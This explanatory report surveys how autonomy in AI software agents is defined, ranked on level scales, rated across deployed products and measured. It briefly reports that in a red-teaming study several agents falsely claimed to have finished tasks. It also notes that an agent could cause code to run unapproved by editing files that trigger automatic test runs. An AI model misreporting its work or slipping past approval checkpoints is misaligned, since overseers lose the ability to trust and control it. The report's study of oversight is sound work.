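# Autonomy in AI software agents: how it is defined and measured, and when people should intervene

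## What does autonomy mean in a software agent?

An AI agent is software, built around an AI model, that pursues a task by taking actions through other programs, observing the results and choosing what to do next. Its autonomy is roughly the extent to which it does this without a person. Companies now sell agents that repair computer code, search the web, deal with customers and operate ordinary desktop programs. The design of each product determines which actions a person must approve, when a person can stop the agent, and what the agent does alone. Roboticists, AI theorists and philosophers had each defined autonomy before anyone built an agent on a language model, and their definitions differ so much that the same simple program can count as highly autonomous or hardly autonomous at all.

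The meaning of "agent" is not much more settled than that of "autonomy". In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, under which a language model directs its own process and tool use. OpenAI's definition is about independence from the user and Anthropic's is about control over method, so a product could meet only one of them. Lassiter and Bent think this confusion causes practical problems, and cite work by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

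### The agent's cycle

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts. The model, a large language model, does the planning. The harness is the program around the model that turns the model's output into actions and the outcome of each action back into input. The scaffold is further software that gives the model particular tools and services, such as a memory or access to a graphical screen. Together, these parts run a loop of planning how to make progress, acting with the tools available and observing the outcome. A single action taken with a tool is known as a tool call.

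Reid and colleagues treat the loop as the defining feature of an agent because it lets software try another strategy when the first one fails. Software that answers one prompt, or passes text through a fixed workflow, cannot do this and so does not qualify. They say an agent "plans" when its output would count as planning if a person had produced it, and they make no claim about understanding or intent.

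Suppose a programmer maintains a booking website whose automated tests have started to fail, and she tells a coding agent to find and fix the fault.

| | The agent's tool call | What comes back | What a person could do here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the tests | One fails: "03/04" should mean 3 April but comes out as 4 March | Approve or refuse the run |
| 2 | Opens the file that reads dates | Some of the code puts the day first, some the month | Answer, if the agent asks which order the site intends |
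| 3 | Edits the file to put the day first | The file changes | Approve the edit, refuse it or correct it |
| 4 | Runs the tests again | A test for American customers now fails | Interrupt, if the agent starts rewriting code that has nothing to do with dates |
| 5 | Edits the American version | The tests pass | Take over, and write the two missing lines by hand |
| 6 | Publishes the new version | Customers see the change | Approve or refuse, for the last time before it affects anyone else |

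These interventions start in different places. Approval starts with a checkpoint in the harness, which holds back a tool call until somebody responds. Answering starts with the agent, which could pick an order at step 2 and carry on without asking. Passing the question to a person is called escalation. Interrupting and taking over start with the programmer, who must first notice that something is wrong. An interruption halts the agent, often with a correction attached. In a takeover, she does some of the agent's steps herself and may hand the job back afterwards. In the coding sessions behind Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, while users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (Anthropic's own model sorted the reasons).

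### In, on and out of the loop

A person is "in the loop" when the agent proceeds only after she approves. In the booking job, she would confirm each of the six tool calls, and the agent would wait if she didn't reply. She is "on the loop" when the agent proceeds unless she stops it. In that case she would see each step on her screen as it happens and could halt the agent at any point. She is "out of the loop" when she can neither approve nor stop the steps, for example when she starts the job in the evening and reads the result the next morning.

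One product can support all of these arrangements. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires approval of each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval and watch instead. The arrangement can also vary by action within a single job. The programmer might let the agent read files unsupervised but insist on approving publication. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by five roles that a user can play, and describes a similar arrangement under the role of "approver". The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or needs a password or sign-off on a consequential step.

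A person is on the loop only if she can see what is happening, understand it, and has a working way to stop it before it takes effect. If the agent sends an email within a second of composing it, someone watching the screen is out of the loop for that email. Anthropic similarly argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and does not require approving every action. Anthropic sells a coding agent and has an interest in that conclusion, though the conclusion does not depend on the interest. Feng and colleagues call an agent "fully autonomous" when the user can only read its logs and press an emergency off-switch. Strictly speaking, even that user is on the loop while she is reading the logs.

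### Four meanings, tried on two programs

Two cases help distinguish the meanings of autonomy. One is a script that copies a company's customer database to a second disk at two o'clock every night, and that nobody has touched since it was written eleven years ago. The other is a very capable coding assistant that asks for permission before every step. The script contains no AI model, so it is not an agent in the sense above. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, excludes traditional automations for that reason, not because they lack independence. The script is therefore a good test of what "autonomy" means by itself.

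In robotics, autonomy commonly means the ability to run for a long time without a human operator. Feng and colleagues build on this, defining an agent's autonomy as how far its developer has designed it to run "without user involvement". Involvement covers everything from direct control to light supervision. By this definition, the script is about as autonomous as software gets, having run for eleven years with no user involvement. The assistant has very little autonomy. Feng and colleagues give almost the same example, a capable agent that has low autonomy because it must consult its user before each action. They also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so a program that takes instructions all day from a second program would count as closely supervised even if no person ever looked at it.

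In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) instead call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience, rather than knowledge its designer built in, determines its behaviour. They imagine a clock whose manufacturer foresaw that the owner would travel to Australia on a certain date and built in a mechanism to move the hands by the right number of hours. The clock would show the right time, but the intelligence would belong to the manufacturer. An agent that looked up every action in a prepared table would have no autonomy and could not adapt if its surroundings changed unexpectedly. In a footnote, they mention the everyday sense of autonomy, "not under the immediate control of a human", but choose this stronger one.

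The backup script is like the textbook chapter's clock. It also resembles the chapter's dung beetle, which still tries to plug its nest after someone has taken away the ball of dung it was carrying. If an engineer moves the database to a new server, the script may go on copying an empty folder every night. The assistant is more autonomous because it reads the test results and changes course, and asking permission doesn't make it less so, but how much more autonomous it is is hard to say. According to a later edition of the chapter, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, an autonomous agent should learn whatever it can to make up for wrong or incomplete prior knowledge. A language model acquired its knowledge from data, which looks like experience, but its developer chose the data and ran the training before the job began, which looks like building knowledge in. The chapter's definition dates from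 1995 and doesn't settle which of these training is.

A third group of writers ties autonomy to goals. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, argued that autonomy is relational and distinguished executive from motivational autonomy. In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) specified that an agent is autonomous from someone in particular, in a given context and for a given goal. In his view, the complete form of autonomy is having goals of one's own, not just freedom in carrying out other people's. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, listed several more kinds and noted that working inside an organisation can limit an agent's autonomy but can also increase it by supplying powers and resources.

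*Autonomy* (Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, 2003) gives the strictest definition. An autonomous agent generates its own goals from motivations, which are lasting preferences that do not derive from anything else. For example, greed is a motivation that might produce the goal of robbing a bank. Something that only serves a goal, such as a knife used to cut a steak, counts as an agent but not an autonomous one. Autonomy has no degrees under this definition, because a system either can generate its own goals or cannot. An autonomous agent can still depend on others, since it may decide for its own reasons to defer to an expert.

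The script fails this test, as the knife does. Perhaps more surprisingly, the assistant fails too. The programmer set its goal, and what it works out for itself (how to find the file, how to settle the date order) is a means to that goal. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term weak autonomy for choosing the means to a given end, and strong autonomy for setting ends. The assistant has at most some weak autonomy, and removing all the permission requests would not give it any strong autonomy.

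The goal-based meaning is still in use. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments that vary how free an AI is from outside control along with how much it generates its own goals and means. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) rejects this meaning, arguing that the origin of a goal is irrelevant and that an agent is autonomous when nobody retains authority over how it pursues the goal. By that standard, the script is not autonomous while its owner can still cancel it, however many years it has run unattended. This definition seems to fit most people's worry about agents better, since they worry less about where a goal came from than about whether anyone can still call it off.

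Anthropic's definition differs from the others mainly in treating autonomy as a property of a whole deployment. Its study defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight, and describes it as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". The model affects autonomy through how readily it stops to ask, the user through how they supervise, and the product through its default settings and checkpoints. Changing any of these changes the agent's autonomy, even if the model stays the same. As evidence, Anthropic notes that its agent's longest uninterrupted runs lengthened smoothly across several model releases, whereas an effect of capability alone should have produced jumps.

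So the assistant currently has little autonomy in this sense too. If the programmer turns on automatic approval, the same software becomes highly autonomous. Something similar happens if she leaves the checkpoints on but clicks "yes" without reading. Feng and colleagues recognise this rubber-stamping as an open problem, but a definition based on what the developer designed does not account for it, unlike Anthropic's.

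The backup script is harder to classify. Anthropic describes minimal autonomy as executing exactly what a human explicitly requested, and the script does nothing else, so it should score low. Yet when Anthropic had its model rate real tool calls for autonomy, automated checks of system health scored among the highest. Those checks may have involved more judgement than a backup does. The model may also have rated them highly because no person appeared in the record, in which case it was rating autonomy in the robotics sense. Anthropic says it uses the term informally and treats the scores as comparative.

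The script needs no supervision because its author made every decision eleven years ago, before the first run. Its autonomy is therefore very high when measured by how long people have left it alone, but close to zero when measured by what it works out from experience, which goals it sets, or how much latitude it has in a deployment.

Writers easily switch between these senses. Within a single section, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) first says that autonomy involves the absence of direct, real-time human intervention. It then contrasts automated AI, which is a product of design, with autonomous AI, which learns from its environment. Finally, it adopts a scale whose top level allows for an agent that develops its own objectives. A reader who agrees that autonomous systems are dangerous may therefore be agreeing to any of three different claims.

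### Capability and agency

Two related terms, capability and agency, add to the confusion. Capability is what an agent can accomplish, and developers usually measure it by success on test tasks. Feng and colleagues define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely, to mean an impetus for action, and acknowledge that some people deny that software can have intentions. An agent with more tools has more agency in this sense.

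Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. Its agency is low because it cannot browse the web, edit a file or send a message. But if it runs continuously in the background of an application, working through large volumes of sums unsupervised, its autonomy is high. An agent that has a browser, a code editor and a document writer, but regularly stops to ask its user for feedback, has more agency and less autonomy. They keep the terms apart because developers can control each separately, by removing tools to limit what an agent can do to the world or adding approval steps to limit what it can do alone.

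Autonomy is also distinct from capability. A developer can let a weak agent work unattended on a simple, well-defined task, or require a strong one to check in at every step. Feng and colleagues acknowledge, however, that capability may influence autonomy. An agent that cannot finish a job unaided will either fail or ask for help, so its ability limits how much independence a developer can give it and still get good results. Within that limit, the developer chooses how much independence to allow.

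Sources also differ in how they use "agency" and "autonomy". *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* treats the two as almost interchangeable because autonomy is the only component of agency that its experiments vary. Anthropic describes an agent that stops to ask the user a question as limiting its own autonomy, but also remarks that stopping to ask is in a sense a form of agency. These descriptions are consistent if the two terms are kept distinct, because the agent is using its capacity to act to bring a person in.

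### The meaning used from here on

From here on, autonomy means the extent to which an agent operates without a person's involvement, unless another definition is given. This adapts the definition from Feng and colleagues in two ways. First, only people's involvement counts, so when one program supervises another, neither becomes less autonomous. Second, autonomy depends on how the agent actually operates, which may differ from how its developer designed it to operate. The second change comes from Anthropic's account and means that a level of autonomy applies to a model in a particular product with a particular user.

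This report defines autonomy as independence from human involvement mainly because approving, correcting and stopping an agent are all forms of involvement, so asking when people should intervene is already asking about autonomy in this sense. An observer can also measure involvement by counting approvals, questions, interruptions or the minutes between them, but cannot tell from a log file whether a goal was the agent's own. Luck and colleagues thought independence was the weaker idea, but granted that it is a useful practical approximation because it comes in degrees.

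The drawback is that the backup script scores very high. Autonomy in this sense doesn't measure how difficult the work was, how much the agent decided or how much damage it could have done, so someone has to assess those separately. Instances of human involvement also differ in importance. Approving a single bank transfer can give a person more control over what matters than approving fifty requests to open a file, which may have no important consequences.

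## How are levels of autonomy defined, and what do they leave out?

For almost fifty years, engineers have used numbered levels to describe how independent a system is from people. A buyer or regulator can use these levels without knowing how a product works. But the scales rank different things, so the same coding assistant can be level 2 on one scale and level 4 on another.

### From undersea vehicles to cars

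*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes ten ways to divide a decision between a computer and a person on the surface operating a machine underwater. At level 1 the person makes the whole decision. From level 2 to level 4 the computer works out the options and then recommends one, which the person is free to ignore. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it announces its choice in time for the person to stop it. At level 7 it does the job and always reports what it did. At level 8 it reports only if the person asks, and at level 9 only if its program determines that the person should know. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

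Levels 5 and 6 correspond to having a person in the loop and on the loop, respectively. Later scales make few of the distinctions found above level 6 and mostly group together everything past the point where a person could object.

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a single number can't describe the whole system. A program might collect and sort every sensor reading automatically but leave the choice of action to an operator. Parasuraman and colleagues were most cautious about automating that choice, particularly where a mistake would have serious consequences.

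The scale that later authors borrowed most often, from the vehicle standards body SAE International, went back to a single number. It defines six levels of driving automation. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the car automates one form of assistance, and at level 2 it combines several, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, with the driver ready to take over. At level 4 it needs no driver under its conditions, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere. SAE attaches the level to the feature in use, so one car can be at level 2 on the motorway and level 0 in a car park. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces the SAE scale back to the undersea scale and cites it as proof that levels can serve as a basis for regulation.

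### What the present scales rank

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels to AI agents in general, ranking a system by how much of the work it can do alone. At A.0, it can act only as its principal (usually the person or people it works for) dictates. At A.1, it performs a single automated task, and at A.2, it performs a range of them while the principal stays ready to take control. At A.3, it does most tasks independently but relies on the principal for "critical determinations". At A.4, it can do everything in certain circumstances, and at A.5, it can do everything without oversight.

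The scale for agents borrows from the one for cars, but its middle level differs. A level 3 car does all of the driving some of the time, whereas an A.3 agent does most of the work and brings the important decisions to a person. Driving also consists of a short, familiar list of tasks, such as steering, braking and watching the road. An agent's work can be divided into any number of tasks, so whether it does "the majority" of them depends on how the work is divided.

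*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks the roles an AI can play. Level 0 involves no AI. In Lassiter and Bent's list, the higher levels are tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and "agent", which here means fully autonomous. Each level brings its own risks, from over-reliance on a writing tool to mass displacement of workers by AI experts. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds that greater capability makes higher levels possible but does not determine which level is appropriate. Feng and colleagues say their own scale departs from earlier ones that tied high capability to high autonomy, but the two groups seem closer on this point than that suggests.

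The two scales use "consultant" for opposite roles. Morris and colleagues use it for an AI that a person calls on for help, while Feng and colleagues use it for a person whom the AI calls on. If a company says it has adopted "the consultant level," the term is ambiguous unless the company also says which scale it means.

*The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (OECD, 2026) uses four levels of "action autonomy", which are the easiest to apply. With no action autonomy, the system recommends and only a person decides whether to act. With low, medium and high action autonomy, a person is in, on and out of the loop, respectively. This is roughly the 1978 scale without its fine distinctions. It works best for single actions, since many products would have several levels at once.

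*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) also starts from the driving levels, but separates L2 from L3 by whether the agent recognises its own limits. An L0 system repeats fixed motions, like a factory arm that keeps moving even if the part is missing. An L1 system only makes suggestions, like a grammar checker. An L2 agent handles well-defined pieces of work alone, like a robot vacuum that cleans a room but needs a person when it meets a new obstacle. An L3 agent also decides when to hand control back. Mirsky's example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound by itself but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. An L4 agent is continuously autonomous, but a person can override it. An L5 agent is fully autonomous in all conditions.

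In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), including Mirsky, applied this scale to agents that ran around the clock with their own email accounts and unrestricted power to run commands. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break them. Shapira and colleagues placed the agents at L2 because the agents could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner. Getting stuck and waiting was not enough for L3. Yet any command an agent ran with nobody watching had the OECD's highest level of autonomy.

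So Mirsky's L3 partly reflects an agent's ability to recognize when it needs help. An L2 agent that makes mistakes and continues alone involves people less than an L3 agent that knows when to ask for help, so an agent could move up this scale while becoming less autonomous in the sense used in this report. *Agents of Chaos* also shows why Sheridan and Verplank's attention to reporting was worth keeping. Several agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the machine showed otherwise. Such an agent would count as level 7 on the 1978 scale because it acts and then reports, but the scale is based on the assumption that the report is true.

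### One research request at five levels

Feng and colleagues base their levels on the user's role, and they illustrate the levels by changing only that role. In each example, the same model works on the same computer with a web browser, a code runner and a document writer. The request is also the same, to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

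At L1 the user is an operator. She does the planning, and the agent helps in whichever tool she is using, doing only what she has requested or approved. It suggests queries when she opens a search engine, summarises a report she is reading when she presses a button, and offers to complete her code after she downloads some data and opens a code editor.

At L2 she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it directly, and they divide the work. She might keep the hypotheses and data analysis and leave the reading to the agent. When the agent finds an article behind a paywall, it tells her, and she decides to skip it. If it starts repeating the same searches or inventing references, she can take over and finish its part.

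At L3, the agent plans and does the work, and the user acts as a consultant. She can tell the agent if she wants to see the research questions before any statistics, and it revises its plan. The agent asks her which literature deserves a closer look and checks its references with her. She can pause it, comment on its document and ask for changes, but she may not be able to take over or freely edit the text herself.

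At L4 she is an approver. The agent shows her its plan without asking what she thinks of it. It chooses the datasets, asks for a password if it reaches a login screen, and otherwise ignores articles it can't open. If an analysis tool needs an access key she doesn't have, the agent changes the analysis. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual document in bullet points and asks her to confirm. An L3 agent might instead have asked her what she wanted from the report.

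At L5 she is an observer. The agent delivers the finished report, with code and charts, and handles any obstacle by trying again or finding a workaround. She can only read the activity log and switch the agent off. Feng and colleagues doubt that this is usually worth the risk, but they can imagine exceptions, such as material so complex that a person's help would introduce errors, or a closed environment where mistakes can't affect the outside world. They suggest L1 for high-stakes work by experts, and L4 for jobs with many small decisions where a wrong one does little harm.

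From L1 to L5, the agent asks the user for less, and the user loses ways of controlling it. From L3 on, she may be unable to take over, and by L5 she can give no input at all. These two changes don't have to go together. A developer could build an agent that never asks for anything but lets the user edit its work, redirect it or take over whenever she likes. It would ask for as little as an L5 agent while allowing as much control as an L2 agent, so none of the five levels describes it.

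### One coding assistant on every scale

Suppose the programmer with the booking website uses an assistant that reads and edits files freely but asks her before running any command. Its edits appear on her screen as it makes them, and she can stop it.

| Scale | What it ranks | Where the assistant falls |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who decides, and what the person hears | 7 for edits, 5 for commands |
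| Parasuraman and colleagues | Automation at each of four stages | High for gathering, analysing and choosing; mixed for acting |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Share of tasks done independently | A.3 |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | 3 if they plan together, 4 if the assistant leads |
| OECD | Whether a person must approve or may only stop an action | Medium for edits, low for commands |
| Mirsky | Independence, including whether the agent knows when to hand over | L2, or L3 if it hands over when out of its depth |
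| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | L4, if it contacts her only for sign-off and blockers |

These placements involve some judgement, but most of the disagreement is over how to treat the permission request. On the OECD's scale, the request determines the level for commands. For Feng and colleagues, it makes the programmer an approver. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would presumably care whether running a command is a critical determination, and often it isn't, because most commands in a job like this just run the tests. For Mirsky, the request should not count, because the harness produces it before every command, whether or not the assistant is in difficulty, so it doesn't show that the assistant can detect when it has misunderstood the job.

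An assistant's level of autonomy can also depend on things outside the assistant. Suppose a programmer lets it edit files freely but requires it to ask before running code. Some projects rerun their tests automatically whenever a file changes. In such a project, the assistant can cause new code to run without her approval by editing a test file, even though its settings haven't changed.

### Objections to a single number

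In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the military's own studies of autonomy levels and concluded that they were little help in design. It said the studies drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator, and implied that a vehicle would stay at one level for an entire mission. In practice, a drone might hold its altitude unaided while a person decides where to point the camera, and this division of work might change completely when the radio link fails.

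*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) similarly rejects the ideas that autonomy has a single dimension and that levels give it a sound scientific basis. It separates self-sufficiency (the ability to manage without help) from self-directedness (freedom from outside control). A highly capable assistant that must ask before every step has a lot of self-sufficiency but very little self-directedness, and averaging the two would hide that difference.

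Mirsky's own examples show why it is difficult to assign an agent a single level. A guide dog shows L2 disobedience when it refuses to cross in front of a car and L3 when it pulls its handler around an obstacle, and it can do both on one walk. The coding assistant likewise operates at two levels on the OECD's scale within a minute, and knowing both is more useful to the programmer than a rating of "low to medium".

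Levels of autonomy also leave out the stakes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate "efficacy" separately, combining how much an agent can change with the kind of environment it acts in. They give the same rating, E.3, to an agent with a small range of actions in the physical world and to a more powerful agent that can affect the world only through human intermediaries. They describe these weightings as a starting point. Feng and colleagues imagine one agent that makes money entirely alone (L5) and another that needs a single click of approval first (L4). The levels differ, but the risks are much the same if the user will readily click.

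Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy*, objected to the assumption that a person must lose control as a machine gains automation. He drew human control and computer automation as two separate axes. Playing the piano involves high control and low automation. An airbag involves low control and high automation, since nobody has time to approve its deployment. A phone's camera is high on both because it sets the focus and exposure itself, while the user chooses the subject and the moment, can override the settings, and sees the result at once. Shneiderman wanted designers to aim for this combination, which one-dimensional scales cannot represent.

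*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) takes the opposing view. Its scale rises as users supply less input and developers write less of the code that determines what happens, and the paper treats every rise as a transfer of control from people to the system. The dispute is partly about whether "control" means what a person does or what she could do if she chose. More autonomy reduces what she does, more or less by definition, but it needn't reduce what she could do. For example, a developer can give the coding assistant a clear display of every edit, a pause button and a reliable way to undo changes without making it consult the user more often.

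It is less clear how far the camera can serve as a model for agents, because a camera takes one picture at a time and shows it immediately. If an agent performs two hundred steps while its user is at lunch, she is out of the loop for all of them, even if she has every control Shneiderman would want her to have.

### The reply that levels are a vocabulary

Most defenders of levels make more modest claims than the ones these critics attack. Morris and colleagues hoped their levels would provide a common language for comparing models and assessing risks, as the driving levels do. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines six levels for AI systems that do research, based on the degree of human intervention, which it explicitly does not treat as a measure of intelligence or scientific merit. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that some gradation is unavoidable in governance, because without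 it regulators would apply identical rules to very different agents, burdening some needlessly and leaving dangerous gaps elsewhere.

The five versions of Feng and colleagues' research request differ only in design decisions. Each level raises its own practical questions, so a team that has agreed on a level at least knows which problems to address. For example, the developer of an L2 agent has to work out how to hand a half-finished task to the user, and the developer of an L4 agent has to keep the user from approving things without thinking.

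This is a good defence of levels as a way to describe one mode of a product or one kind of action, but it is weaker when the levels are used outside design. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts Feng and colleagues' levels to describe how much freedom an agent has, and says that higher levels require more rigorous controls. If a company applied only that rule, it would guard an L5 agent that sorts holiday photographs more closely than an L4 agent that transfers money. Feng and colleagues propose certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Setting a maximum allows for an agent whose level varies, but it still doesn't account for the stakes of the agent's actions.

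### How deployed agents rate

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five user roles to 30 widely used products. Kevin Feng worked on both the scale and the Index. The team used documentation, demonstrations and correspondence with developers but did not test how the agents behave, so the ratings describe published designs as of the end of 2025. The team included only products capable of at least L2, so the Index can't show how common less autonomous software is.

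Chat assistants, the largest consumer group, generally operate at L1 to L3 because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. Browser agents, which click and type on websites, operate at L4 to L5. Users of two of the five browser agents could not easily intervene between sending a request and getting the result. On business platforms, an employee building an agent works with the software at L1 or L2, but the finished agent often runs at L3 to L5, and an incoming email or a database change may trigger it with nobody present.

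Almost every rating is a range, as critics of levels would have predicted. Staufer and colleagues rate an ordinary chat at L1 and the "deep research" mode of the same kind of product at L3 to L5. They rate ChatGPT Agent at L2 to L4, partly because it asks for approval at sensitive points such as a checkout, and Perplexity's Comet browser at L4 to L5. HubSpot's Breeze, a business platform, is rated L1 to L3 during design and L5 in automatic use. Staufer and colleagues worry that someone typing into a single chat window may not anticipate which requests will get an answer and which will trigger actions on real websites.

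The Index also recorded each agent's controls, which are often more informative than its level. Three command-line agents ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying, and five products offer a mode for watching critical actions live. Twenty of the 30 agents document some way to pause or stop them. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a run for four others that act autonomously (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n). These four may have undocumented stop controls. If they don't, they give users less control than L5, which includes an emergency off-switch.

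## How can an agent's autonomy be measured in tests?

Staufer and colleagues rated agents based on what their developers publish. To check these ratings, researchers must either read the program that runs an agent or give the agent tasks and record what happens. They have proposed ways to do both but disagree about what to record. METR's time horizon, the number people quote most often, doesn't measure autonomy, although METR's definition of it includes the word "autonomously".

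### Inspecting the code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score an agent's autonomy by reading its orchestration code, without running the agent. This code passes messages between the model, its tools and the user, and is much the same as Reid and colleagues' "harness". Cihon and colleagues look for the settings that determine what the agent can do and when it has to consult somebody. Reading code takes few resources, and an agent that isn't running can't break anything, so the method could in principle cover very many programs.

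Cihon and colleagues tried the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. AutoGen suits the method because many relevant settings have fixed names. One of them, `human_input_mode`, has three values: "always" (the agent asks for input after every step), "terminate" (it consults the user about when to stop) and "never". Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications on five attributes. Actions and environment make up the category "impact", and the other three make up "oversight".

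| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Middle | Highest autonomy | Applications at each level | Rater agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Specific tools set up in advance | Can run any code | 0, 2, 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Container with limits on internet, memory and computing | Container | Internet and the host machine | 1, 2, 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of exchanges | Flexible, with a maximum number of exchanges | No maximum | 2, 5, 3 | 0.67 |
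| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about stopping | Never consults the user | 2, 1, 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboard or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 5, 5, 0 | 0.47 |

Seven of the ten AutoGen applications never consulted the user, and eight could run any code. The sample was small, and Cihon and colleagues chose it partly for popularity, so these counts don't describe AutoGen applications in general. Several of the ten are also platforms where users build their own agents and choose the settings.

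Most of the developers kept AutoGen's defaults, but Composio consistently overrode the one that confines code to a container, a sealed-off part of the machine. If developers usually keep the defaults, whoever writes a popular framework has a good deal of influence over how autonomous other people's agents are.

The agreement figures are Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. The overall figure was a respectable 0.64. Agreement was lowest for actions, such as whether a program can run code. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers often add their own tools or a second framework, and the AutoGen settings don't reveal either. For observability, the raters struggled to separate logs that help developers find faults from displays that tell users what is going on. The paper's table of scores puts five applications at the lowest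 level of autonomy for observability, but its text says none scored there.

The human-in-the-loop scores have better agreement, but two of them are hard to reconcile. Cihon and colleagues describe the same arrangement in Dream Team, which develops software, and GraphRAG, which reasons from a body of data: one sub-agent brings in a person, and the sub-agents that do the work don't. The scoring rules put such a mixture in the middle, yet GraphRAG has the lowest autonomy score for this attribute and Dream Team has the highest. The right score in such cases isn't obvious. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval for every mouse click. They suspect that the answer depends on which actions require approval.

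The impact scores are closer to what Feng and colleagues call agency than to independence from people. This matters little because Cihon and colleagues don't add the five scores together. A regulator could use the oversight scores as a rough guide to autonomy and the impact scores to record what is at stake.

The main weakness of code inspection is that it can't show how the agent and its user behave together. The setting "always" in the booking-site programmer's agent doesn't show whether she reads its requests before approving them. AutoGen also lets a developer add an automatic reply, so an agent set to wait for her after every step may carry on after a delay if she says nothing. She is then on the loop at best, though the setting suggests that she is in it. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check that needs few resources, but object that it misses these interactions,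 which they think determine the user's role.

### Adding help until the agent succeeds

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent attempts benchmark tasks while a standby user, either a person or another AI, is available to help. The tester first chooses the minimum score, T, that counts as success.

In the first round the standby user does nothing. If the agent reaches T, it is an L5 agent, the kind whose user only observes. If it falls short, the tester repeats the tasks with the standby user acting as an L4 approver, who can accept or refuse what the agent proposes. In the next round the user can also give feedback and advice, as an L3 consultant, and so on down to L1, where the user directs the work. The standby user logs everything she does, and the tester assigns a level from the log of the round in which the agent reached T. If T is 80% and a coding agent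 scores 60% alone, 65% with approvals and 85% with advice, it would be rated L3. Because an L1 rating takes five rounds, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects and moving up or down from there.

Feng and colleagues offer this procedure as a sketch and report no experiment. They also describe its aim in two ways, a problem that an experiment wouldn't fix. They first say that an evaluation of autonomy should measure how much user involvement an agent *requests* to complete a task, but the procedure looks for the minimum involvement the agent *needs* to reach T. The amount it requests depends largely on its design, while the amount it needs depends largely on its ability, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate from autonomy.

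Their own example of a capable agent with low autonomy, one that must consult its user before each action, shows the difficulty. Its first-round result depends on how the tester interprets "without user involvement". If she leaves the approval checkpoints on, the agent stops at its first request and scores nothing, then passes in the second round, when somebody approves its requests. It gets L4, which is reasonable. If she turns the checkpoints off so that the agent can run alone, it passes in the first round and gets L5, the highest rating, even though it was designed to consult its user before every action.

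The opposite case is a mediocre agent whose developer gave it no way to receive input. It also scores 60% alone. The later rounds call for approvals and advice, which the agent can't receive, so it never reaches T and never gets a level. It would be more sensible to call it an L5 agent with mediocre performance. Lowering T to 50% would give it an L5 rating without any change to its code. Replacing its model with a better one would have the same effect.

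The assisted evaluation mostly measures an agent's ability to succeed unaided, and it reflects the agent's design only if the tester leaves the design's checkpoints in place. That ability still matters to a company that wants to run an agent overnight and needs to know how much help it requires to be useful. But Feng and colleagues want the evaluation to support their proposed certificates, which set a maximum level of autonomy, and it seems to be the wrong test for that purpose. An agent that fails alone and passes with advice may have pressed on in the first round and made mistakes, so the result doesn't show that it would stop and wait for advice.

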